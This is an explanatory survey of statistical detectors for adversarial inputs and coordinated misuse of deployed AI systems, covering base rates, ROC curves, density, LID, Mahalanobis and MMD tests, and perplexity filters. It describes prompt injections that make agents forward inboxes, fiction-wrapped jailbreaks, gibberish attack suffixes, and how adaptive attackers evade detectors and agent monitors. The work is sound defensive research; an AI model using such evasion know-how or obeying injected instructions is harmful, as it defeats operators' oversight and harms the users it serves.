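# Detecting adversarial inputs and coordinated manipulation of deployed AI systems by anomaly and model disagreement

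## What these detectors look for and how they are judged

Organisations that run AI systems for the public use automated detectors to notice attempts to manipulate those systems. The detectors can't observe intent, so they rely on statistical signs: an input unlike normal traffic, models that stop agreeing about an input, or accounts that behave too much alike. Automated attack detection is older than modern AI. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two strategies that had already been used in computer security for years. Signature detection looks for the marks of known attacks, while anomaly detection flags anything unusual to try to catch attacks that nobody has seen before.

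A newer variant compares models with each other. If several models that usually agree give different answers to one input, somebody may have tampered with that input. How good disagreement is as evidence of an attack, and of a coordinated attack in particular, depends on what the attack looks like, how often harmless inputs also cause disagreement, and how rare attacks are.

### The attacks

An adversarial input is an input designed to make an AI system err or break its rules. In the standard example, an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign so that a vision model reads it as a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists this among the well-known cases, along with some from outside the laboratory. In the second half of 2020, for example, the identity-checking service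 ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face recognition step that several US states relied on for unemployment claims.

Language models brought two further attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, perhaps by wrapping a forbidden request in fiction. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them. For example, someone sends an email containing an order to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the recipient's AI assistant reads the email and obeys. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that the two attacks often need different responses. In a jailbreak the user is the adversary, so refusing is often right. The victim of an injection is usually a legitimate user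 whose task still needs doing, so a defence that drops the task has also failed.

Other attacks consist of many inputs, each of which can look normal. A fraud ring can divide a forbidden project into innocent-looking questions and send them from different accounts. A competitor can ask a model a very large number of ordinary questions and train its own model on the answers. AI companies have documented this practice, known as distillation, on their own services. People can also plant material that a system will later rely on, by casting coordinated votes in a public ranking of models or by slipping a document into the collection that a model searches before it answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which one planted document was enough to steer a model's output.

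### Three kinds of evidence

A defender can examine a single input, several models' answers to that input, or traffic patterns over time and across accounts.

A detector that examines each input separately can catch an altered image if the alteration leaves statistical traces, a jailbreak if the wording is strange, and an injection or planted document if it contains commands where a reader would expect plain information. It is nearly useless against distillation, coordinated voting, or a project divided into pieces, because each question, vote, or piece could have come from an honest customer.

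Comparing models' answers can help when the attacker has fitted the input to a particular model. An image altered to fool one classifier may not fool others, so two models might label it a stop sign while a third labels it a speed limit sign. An ensemble runs several models on the same input, and a disagreement score measures how far their answers differ. A defender with only one model can get a similar score by giving it slightly altered copies of the input. The method assumes that the attack does not work equally well on every model or copy, but Vassilev and colleagues describe many attacks that carry over from one model to another. It also helps little against distillation, which can rely on ordinary questions that models mostly answer alike.

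If distillation, divided misuse and planted votes are detectable at all, they should show up in traffic records, through volume, timing, or accounts that send suspiciously similar requests. These records can also help detect an attacker who tests many versions of an input before finding one that works. They are of little help against an attack that arrives complete in one request from a new account.

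Disagreement between models cannot establish coordination by itself, because it is measured on one input at a time and coordination is a relation among many inputs and the people who sent them. At best, a defender could find that inputs from supposedly unrelated accounts produce the same pattern of disagreement, which requires traffic records as well as the models' outputs.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

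Whatever the evidence, a detector usually reduces it to a score, and an alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold. Statisticians would recognise a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the case is harmless, and a high score is a reason to reject it. With $s$ for the score and $t$ for the threshold, two probabilities describe how well the test works:

$$\text{detection rate} = P(s \ge t \mid \text{attack}), \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = P(s \ge t \mid \text{harmless}).$$

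The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case raises both rates. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Flagging cases at random gives the straight diagonal between those corners, and a useful detector's curve lies above it.

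Researchers often summarise the ROC curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, but only very low rates are practical on a busy service. With 10 million requests a day, a false-positive rate of 10% means about a million false alarms daily.

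Neither rate answers the question that an analyst has on opening an alarm, namely how likely it is to be real. That quantity is the precision, the share of alarms that are attacks. It depends on a third number, the base rate $\pi$, which is the share of all traffic that is actually hostile:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-positive rate}}.$$

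### Why most alarms are false

If 1 in 100,000 of those 10 million daily requests is hostile, there are 100 attacks a day. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 99 of them, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

Axelsson made this argument about computer networks. It concerns the base-rate fallacy, which is judging an alarm by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing tested for is. He imagined a small installation that logged a million audit records a day, grouped into 100,000 events, of which two were intrusions. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. For two thirds of them to be real, the rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000. He concluded that such a system is limited by how well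 it suppresses false alarms, because improving the detection rate hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. In the example above, too, a perfect detection rate would catch one more attack a day but leave precision at about 1%.

The calculation can also be done in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 990 here. That is strong evidence by any ordinary standard, but it only raises the odds from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, so the alarm is still probably false. The same arithmetic applies to disagreement between models, which can be good evidence of an attack without being enough to justify blocking anyone.

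The next table keeps the detector and the volume of traffic fixed and changes only the base rate.

| Hostile share of requests | Attacks a day | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 800,000 | 792,000 | 9,200 | 99% |
| 2% | 200,000 | 198,000 | 9,800 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |

The ROC curve is identical in all four rows, which is why a published AUROC is a poor guide to how well a detector will work in use. Recent detectors are also a good deal worse than the one in the table. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied programs that monitor AI agents (language models that act through tools such as mail clients and payment services) for signs that a prompt injection has taken them over. One of their detectors had a respectable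 AUROC of 0.879, and at its threshold it had a detection rate of 77% and a false-positive rate of 19%. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. They also audited eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. None of the eleven varied that share.

Hardly anyone knows the true base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, assumes 8%, which it describes as only the closest available proxy. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, which seems the only honest approach. It also suggests checking only at high-value moments, such as before a large transfer, when hostile cases are a larger share of the total. Operators can get a similar effect by passing flagged requests to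 a second, more careful detector.

The base rate also depends on what counts as one case, a difficulty that Axelsson raised and left open. If the 100 hostile requests in the example all come from one account among a million, only 1 account in a million is hostile, which looks worse than 1 request in 100,000. But the detector can now judge that account on all 100 requests. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which deals with misuse spread over a sequence of requests, defines errors for whole histories. A miss is an unsafe history that the monitor classes as safe, and a false positive is a useful, harmless history that it classes as risky. An error rate measured on single requests therefore does not apply directly to histories or accounts.

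### Attackers who adapt

A detector's detection rate is an average over the attacks the evaluator happened to collect. The discussion so far has treated it as fixed, like the sensitivity of a medical test, but human attackers can change what they send. *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019), the proceedings of a US National Academies workshop, records the computer scientist Anish Athalye's more general point that machine learning performs very well in the average case but terribly in the worst case, which is the case that matters for security.

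An adaptive attacker knows of the detector and plans around it. In a study by He and colleagues, the adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the system responds, whereas a static attacker prepares it in advance and never queries the target. On one model, the success rate of the best attack, averaged over several prompt-injection defences, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Part of that gap may come from the choice of test cases, since they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. However, other trials also suggest that adaptive attacks are effective. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites one in which they succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight defences tested.

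The same paper claims that a detector which scores ten percent better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder to evade. It also suggests that attackers may find disagreement between models hard to manipulate. This hypothesis is the main reason to take detectors that use it seriously, but only tests with attackers who know about the ensemble can settle it. Such tests are scarce. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included adaptive attackers.

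If attackers in the worked example adapted to the detector and cut its detection rate from 99% to 50%, the operator would miss half the attacks but still receive the same 10,000 false alarms, because those come from harmless users. The daily number of alarms would fall by about half a percent, too little for anyone to notice.

### Unusual and hostile

An anomaly score measures how far an input, or a group of inputs, departs from normal traffic. A score above the threshold shows only that the case is unlike the normal cases used to set the threshold. The case may still be harmless, and an attack that resembles normal traffic may score below the threshold.

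Unusual inputs are often harmless. A new product feature, a school holiday or a user writing in a rare dialect will all produce inputs that the detector has rarely processed. A change in the inputs a system receives, malicious or not, is called distribution shift, and it can raise both anomaly and disagreement scores. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector, itself an ensemble of models, which sent inputs to human analysts when its classification was uncertain. Among 4,600 of these inputs, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, about 2%. The rest were presumably just hard to classify.

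Conversely, an attack can look entirely normal. The questions in a distillation campaign may be ordinary, and Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial inputs can come from the same distribution as the model's training data. Axelsson had already warned that when a system learns from experience what is normal, an intruder may gradually teach it to accept his behaviour.

Training a detector on examples of attacks helps less than one might expect. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that specialised detectors often reacted to superficial patterns in a prompt instead of its harmfulness, and that GPT-4 outperformed them all when simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on the text of agent sessions and got an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999. On sessions from a different benchmark it scored 0.520, close to guessing, because it had learned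 the templates used to generate the first benchmark's data.

Harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks, called "hard negatives", can lower a detector's precision. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 38.7% of them, compared with 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harmless cases the evaluator counted.

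## Measuring how far an input lies from normal data

An anomaly score needs a definition of distance, and pixel distance works badly for detecting adversarial inputs. An attacker may change each pixel in a photo of a stop sign so slightly that the altered photo is closer to the original than any other photo is, which makes it look normal by this measure. From 2017 onwards, researchers therefore tried measuring distance between the classifier's internal activations instead.

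A neural network classifier passes an image through layers, each of which converts the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The final layer converts the list it receives into a probability for every class. That input to the final layer, written $\phi(x)$ for an image $x$, serves as an embedding, because training pushes the lists for images of the same class close together. If an attack makes the network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the image's embedding must have moved. A detector can check whether the new embedding lies where those of real speed limit signs usually do.

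Early tests of this idea mostly used small image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny colour photos in 10 and 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). The results are weak evidence about current systems, but researchers still use the scores these tests evaluated.

### Kernel density

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that real images occupy only a thin, curved region of the space of all possible pixel patterns. They also assumed that an attack pushes a picture off that region, because it changes the classifier's answer without changing what the picture shows.

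To set up the detector, the defender passes the training images through the finished network and stores their feature vectors. When a new image $x$ arrives, the network assigns it a class $t$, and the defender compares it with the stored images $X_t$ of that class:

$$\hat K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

A stored image adds almost 1 to the sum if its features nearly match those of $x$, and almost 0 if they are far away. The anomaly score is $-\log \hat K(x)$, so a high score means $x$ has few close neighbours in the class the network chose for it. The detector compares the altered stop sign with speed limit signs, even though it may still lie near other stop signs.

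The defender also has to choose the bandwidth $\sigma$, which sets how close a training image must be to count as near. If it is too small, every gap between training images looks empty and harmless images score high. If it is too large, the estimate smooths over the gaps where attacks might lie.

Feinman and colleagues ran four attacks, one of them in two versions. On MNIST, 90% to 99% of the altered images had a lower density than their originals. On CIFAR-10, the share ranged from 70% to 99%, depending on the attack. They also made copies with random noise about as large as the attacks' changes and counted these as harmless, so a detector could not do well by flagging every noisy image.

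The density score fails when the altered image lands very close to real members of the wrong class. A second score, meant to cover such cases, measures how much the network's answers vary when some of its neurons are switched off at random. This is a measure of disagreement, as is feature squeezing, which compares a model's answers on an image and on simplified copies of it. Combining the density and variation scores gave an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN.

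Those figures came from attacks that ignored the detector. Later in 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, re-evaluated ten detectors, including kernel density detection, and found them unreliable against adaptive attackers.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two points can have equally dense surroundings but differ in how their neighbours are arranged. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a normal and an adversarial point have the same kernel density, the same average distance to their neighbours and the same number of neighbours nearby. Their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) differs, at about 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

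Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points are spread evenly, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours along a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by eight in a solid. In $m$ dimensions the factor is $2^m$, so the growth determines the dimension.

Ma and colleagues expected attacks to raise this number. Images of one class vary in relatively few ways, so they form something like a low-dimensional sheet. An attack can change every pixel independently and push the image off the sheet, to a point whose nearest neighbours come from several sheets.

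To estimate LID, the defender finds the $k$ nearest normal images and orders their distances from $r_1$ (the nearest) to $r_k$ (the furthest):

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}.$$

If four neighbours lie at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the estimate is about 1.7. If they lie at 0.7, 0.85, 0.95 and 1, it is about 7. A high estimate is suspicious and means that the neighbours are all almost equally far away.

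Ma and colleagues calculated one LID value for every layer of the network, using 20 or 30 neighbours from random batches of 100 normal images. They combined the values with a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and trained its weights on normal, noisy and attacked images. The weights therefore depend on the attacks that the defender could produce beforehand.

Against the strongest attack tested, LID reached an AUROC of 0.992 on MNIST, 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and 0.976 on SVHN. Feinman's two scores combined reached 0.954, 0.938 and 0.907. LID was worse at detecting the simplest attack on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.824.

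Ma and colleagues also attacked their own detector using knowledge of how it worked. The attack failed on 95.7% to 100% of 1,000 images, depending on the dataset and the version of the detector. This is weak evidence that the detector is secure, because the attack may have been poor. Two months later, *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) reported that LID was ineffective on adversarial images made for a different model.

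### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the stored images with a short summary of them. For each class $c$, they averaged the feature vectors of its $N_c$ training images. They then pooled the deviations of all $N$ training images from their class averages into a single covariance matrix, which records how much the features normally vary in each direction and which of them vary together:

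$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}.$$

The score of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

$$s(x) = \min_c\, \big(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c\big).$$

A high value is suspicious. (Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front and treat the result as a confidence, so in their paper a low value is suspicious.)

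The inverse covariance matrix scales distance by how much the normal data varies. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, an image that is 3 units from the average on the first feature gets an unremarkable score of 1, while an image that is 3 units from the average on the second gets a score of 36.

The method assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution and that these distributions all have the same shape. Lee and colleagues supported this assumption by assigning each image to the class whose average features were nearest, which was about as accurate as using the network itself. They improved the detector by combining scores from several layers and by changing each image slightly to make its score more normal before measuring it, which widened the gap between normal and abnormal images.

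On CIFAR-10, with one type of network, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.958 against the strongest attack, compared with 0.822 for LID. Ma and colleagues had reported 0.989 for LID against a similar attack on another network, so these numbers do not transfer well between set-ups. The Mahalanobis detector's lowest AUROC was 0.776 against attacks it had been tuned on and 0.722 against attacks it had not been tuned on.

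The same paper shows why a high score is poor evidence of an attack. Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 on images of house numbers from SVHN, which are harmless but unlike anything in its training data. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal images, the full detector flagged 96.4% of the house numbers. They considered this a success because they wanted one detector for all abnormal inputs. But an operator whose customers started uploading house numbers would get many alarms even though no one was attacking the system.

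### Attacks missing from the tuning data

*Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) independently compared LID, Mahalanobis distance and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples, with a detector that combined all three. Across two networks, three datasets and four attacks, the combined detector had the best AUROC in 22 of 24 settings, including one tie.

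In those tests, the designers had tuned each detector on the attack it would face. Craighero and colleagues then took detectors tuned only on FGSM, a fast and simple attack, and tested them on three more elaborate attacks, BIM, DeepFool and CW. The table gives AUROCs for some of the settings, first for detectors tuned on the attack they faced and then for those tuned only on FGSM.

| Attack and dataset | LID | Mahalanobis | One-class SVM | Combination |
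|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, CIFAR-100 | 0.98 → 0.31 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.99 → 0.60 |
| DeepFool, SVHN | 0.92 → 0.67 | 0.96 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.75 | 0.96 → 0.69 |
| CW, CIFAR-10 | 0.82 → 0.78 | 0.96 → 0.85 | 0.96 → 0.95 | 0.96 → 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.31 is worse than guessing, because the detector usually scored attacked images as more normal than harmless ones. Lee and colleagues had measured 0.69 for LID in nominally the same setting, so implementation details matter too.

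The combination also did badly in that row, although two of its three parts worked well. The weights learned on FGSM did not suit BIM, and LID probably made the combined result worse. Adding detectors therefore doesn't guarantee better detection. Craighero and colleagues expected attackers to find it hard to fool three different detectors at once, but they left tests with adaptive attackers to future work.

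### Tree ensembles

Many systems that process tables of data, such as customer or transaction records, use decision trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests ("is this value below 5?") until it reaches a leaf, an end point that holds a prediction. A tree ensemble adds up the predictions of many trees.

*Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, by Devos, Perini and colleagues, uses the list of leaves that an input reaches, one per tree, as a counterpart to the feature space of a neural network. On a housing dataset with 20,600 examples, an ensemble of only eight small trees had 385,214 possible lists, and ensembles in practice are much larger. Ordinary data therefore cover only a fraction of the possible lists. Devos and colleagues guessed that attacks end up in the rest, since an attacker changes a few values just enough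 to switch some trees to leaves that favour the wrong answer.

The set-up requires no extra training. The defender passes the correctly classified training examples through the ensemble and stores their leaf lists, grouped by class. For a new input with predicted class $\hat y$, the score counts the trees in which its leaf differs from that of the closest stored example in the class:

$$s(x) = \min_{o' \in R_{\hat y}} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\ell_m(x) \neq o'_m\big].$$

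Here $M$ is the number of trees, $\ell_m(x)$ is the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $m$, and $R_{\hat y}$ is the set of stored lists. In an ensemble of 100 trees, an input that shares 95 leaves with its closest match scores 5, while an input that shares only 60 scores 40 and is much more suspicious.

Devos and colleagues simulated deployment on eight datasets with three types of tree ensemble. Each test set contained 2,000 normal inputs and 2,000 adversarial ones produced by four attacks. Their detector's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 1.00, while general-purpose anomaly detectors, which used only the input values, mostly scored between 0.5 and 0.8. An adversarial input can therefore have quite ordinary values but take a very unusual path through the model.

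They also tested the ensemble's uncertainty as a warning sign. This worked better than the leaf score when the attack had barely changed the prediction, because the ensemble was then close to undecided. When the attack produced a confident wrong answer, the uncertainty score fell to between 0.63 and 0.76 on average, while the leaf score stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. An operator who reviews only uncertain predictions would miss many of these errors.

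The leaf score is also quick to compute, taking less than 0.2 milliseconds per input on six of the eight datasets. On the largest dataset, keeping only a tenth of the stored examples cut the time by 97% with hardly any loss of accuracy.

The paper includes a proof that inputs with improbable leaf lists score higher on average than other inputs. However, the proof assumes that such lists also have few normal examples near them, and it does not show that attackers must produce them. None of the four attacks tried to keep the leaf score low, so the results apply to attackers who do not know about the detector. The test also used equal numbers of attacks and normal inputs, which makes it much easier than detecting attacks in real traffic, for the reasons Axelsson gave.

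### Testing a whole batch

A defender can also collect many inputs and test whether the group as a whole differs from normal data. This can work even when each input looks acceptable on its own.

Suppose that harmless inputs have anomaly scores with a standard deviation of 1, and that attacks score only 0.3 higher on average. At a 5% false-positive rate, a detector that judges each input separately would catch about 9% of the attacks, barely more than the 5% it would catch by flagging inputs at random. The average of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a detector that tests the average of 100 attacks would flag it about 91% of the time at the same false-positive rate.

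The advantage quickly disappears when hostile inputs are mixed with normal ones. If only 10 of the 100 inputs are hostile, the average rises by 0.03 instead of 0.3, and the detection rate falls back to about 9%.

Statisticians call the general method a two-sample test. Its null hypothesis is that two samples, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $y_1,\dots,y_n$, come from the same distribution. A common measure of the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

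$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F}\big|\,\mathbb E_{X\sim P}[f(X)] - \mathbb E_{Y\sim Q}[f(Y)]\,\big|.$$

In words, it takes the function $f$, from a permitted set $\mathcal F$, whose average differs most between the two distributions. An average of pixel brightness might be the same for normal and attacked images while some more complicated average differs. For a suitable set of functions, the defender does not have to search for $f$, because a kernel $k(x,y)$, which measures the similarity of two inputs, gives a direct estimate:

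$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big[k(x_i,x_j)+k(y_i,y_j)-k(x_i,y_j)-k(y_i,x_j)\Big].$$

The first two terms measure similarity within each sample, and the last two measure similarity between the samples. If both samples come from the same distribution, the terms cancel out on average. A large positive value means inputs resemble others in their own sample more than those in the other sample.

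The defender can use a permutation test to set the threshold for the MMD. The test pools the two samples, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large the MMD gets by chance. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test flags the batch if the original MMD exceeds 95% of the shuffled values.

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) applied a test of this kind to MNIST digits, Android apps and medical data from blood samples. They drew random samples of a given size from the attacked and the normal data, ran the test, and repeated this 200 times. They counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 tests flagged it. A sample of 50 was enough for most attacks, though some needed only 10 and one attack on MNIST needed 100. Even with 500 images, the test never reliably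 caught an attack that changed about one pixel per digit to fool a decision tree.

As Carlini and Wagner point out, these numbers depend on the test comparing a set known to be natural with a set that is either entirely adversarial or entirely natural. This is a generous assumption, because a service whose traffic is 0.1% hostile would first have to find a nearly pure batch of attacks. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that the test also can't identify which inputs in a flagged batch are adversarial. To do that, they trained a classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs, which means the defender must again judge each input individually.

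Harmless changes can also produce a large MMD. In sets of 1,000 digits, Grosse and colleagues measured 0.105 between normal training and test images, 0.603 for the strongest version of one attack, and 2.159 for images that had only been reduced in detail. On a photo service, such a test might react more strongly to a new compression format than to an attack.

Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment on CIFAR images with a stronger attack, and the test failed even with 10,000 images. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant changes to detect adversarial examples.

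Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure and attributed it to how earlier researchers had used the test. The standard Gaussian kernel compares images pixel by pixel, which is a poor measure of their similarity. Gao and colleagues replaced it with a kernel that uses features from a trained classifier. Earlier work had also left the kernel's settings untuned, so they chose the settings that maximised the estimated detection rate.

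Their other correction reduces false alarms. The permutation test assumes that inputs are independent, but an attacker may produce several altered images from one original. Near-copies carry less information than separate images, so the shuffles underestimate how much the MMD varies by chance, and the test flags too many batches. Gao and colleagues measured stronger dependence among attacked images than among natural ones. They replaced the shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which allows for dependence and brought the false-positive rate back to its intended level.

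With these changes, they found that MMD does detect adversarial data, contrary to the 2017 conclusion. The correction also matters if an operator applies MMD to account traffic, where samples are normally dependent because ordinary users, too, send near-copies of the same request.

### Current uses

Researchers still build on these methods. *USAD* (2026), a detector for batches of images, treats detection as a two-sample test and uses the test by Gao and colleagues as a baseline.

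Mahalanobis distance has also been applied to language models. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) shows that attackers can defeat JBShield, a defence that looks for signs of jailbreaks in a model's internal activations, and proposes a replacement that measures each prompt's Mahalanobis distance from legitimate prompts. The legitimate prompts include openly harmful requests, because the detector is meant to catch only manipulation and the model is left to refuse those requests itself. The paper reports that the new detector works well on several types of jailbreak, which is encouraging, but many of the image detectors also performed well in the papers that introduced them.

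### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Re-evaluations can only show that a particular detector fails, but a theorem Florian Tramèr published in 2022 gives a more general reason to doubt claims of very strong detection. It shows that anyone with a detector robust to every attack within a distance $\varepsilon$ could use it to build a classifier robust to every attack within $\varepsilon/2$. Robust classifiers are notoriously hard to build, and many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier.

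Let $f$ be a classifier with a detector attached, so that for each input it either gives a label or rejects the input. Take a clean image $z$ whose correct label is $y$. The system is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on $z$ if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts $z$ and gives it the label $y$.
- For every image within $\varepsilon$ of $z$, it either gives the label $y$ or rejects the image.

The new classifier, $g$, cannot reject inputs. Given an input $x$, it searches the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$ until it finds one that $f$ accepts, then returns $f$'s label for that image.

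To see why this works, suppose that an attacker has moved $z$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to produce $x$.

1. The search always finds something, because $z$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$ and $f$ accepts $z$.
2. Whatever image $x'$ the search finds, it lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, and $x$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$. By the triangle inequality, $x'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $z$.
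3. Within that distance, $f$ never accepts an image and gives it a wrong label. Since $f$ accepted $x'$, its label must be $y$.

So $g$ classifies $x$ correctly. The distance is halved because the attacker's move and the search in the second step each use up half of $\varepsilon$.

The argument holds for each image separately, so it also applies to real systems, which are robust on only some images. Suppose the classifier mislabels 5% of clean images, the detector wrongly rejects another 5%, and an attacker who can move up to $\varepsilon$ could find an undetected error for a further 10%. Then $f$ is robust on the remaining 80%, and $g$ would correctly classify at least 80% of images under any attack within $\varepsilon/2$.

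Nobody could run $g$ in practice, because even a tiny CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the search would have to cover every small change to all of them. But $g$ needs no training data beyond what $f$ used, so its existence would mean that the data already contain enough information for a very robust classifier.

This lets readers check a paper's claims. They can halve the distance at which the paper claims robust detection and compare the implied classifier with the best robust classifiers built so far. If the implied classifier is far better, the detector was probably tested against weak attacks, though the authors may have made a much bigger discovery than they realised. The check applies only to claims about every possible attack within a given distance. Most of the image papers above report an AUROC on a collection of known attacks, which doesn't imply that a robust classifier exists.

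Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at distance $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects any input $x$ unless the classifier gives the same label to every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. Clean images pass this check. If an attacker moves a clean image by up to $\varepsilon$, the midpoint between the original and the attacked image lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels that midpoint correctly, so the attacked image either gets the correct label too or fails the check. Robust detection and robust classification are therefore equally hard, apart from the factor of two in distance and the computing time.

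The theorem does not rule out a fast robust detector, even if no fast classifier is equally robust. It also allows for detectors that catch a useful share of the attacks within some distance but not all of them, which may be enough for an operator who has other defences.

It also does not cover detectors that judge batches or account histories, because $f$ takes one input at a time. It assumes that the attack is a small change to a clean input and leaves the correct label the same. That describes an altered stop sign well, but a jailbreak written from scratch may not have started from any harmless prompt, and there is no agreed measure of the distance between two prompts.

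## Spotting abnormal prompts to language models

A language model can, however, measure how surprising a single prompt is, because it assigns a probability to any text. The first detectors of attacks on language models used that probability. Later detectors use the model's internal activations, as the image detectors did. Google now runs some of these later detectors on its public Gemini service.

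### Perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability. The perplexity of a text $x$ with $T$ tokens is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Fluent text has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the words before it.

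Perplexity became interesting as a warning sign in 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues published a program that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a forbidden request when added to it. The search doesn't select for readability, so it usually produces gibberish with a very high perplexity. A person who wraps the same request in a short story writes ordinary sentences, and the prompt scores about as low as any other story because perplexity depends on how odd the wording is, not on what the prompt asks for.

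Suppose that each ordinary token has a probability of 1/20 and each attack token a probability of 1/2,000. A prompt with 20 of each has a perplexity of $\sqrt{20 \times 2000} = 200$, ten times that of ordinary text. If the same 20 attack tokens follow 380 ordinary ones, the perplexity is only $20^{0.95} \times 2000^{0.05} \approx 25$, which a harmless prompt with a few unusual names could easily reach. Many detectors therefore score short windows of text separately. A ten-token window inside the attack string has a perplexity of 2,000 however long the rest of the prompt is.

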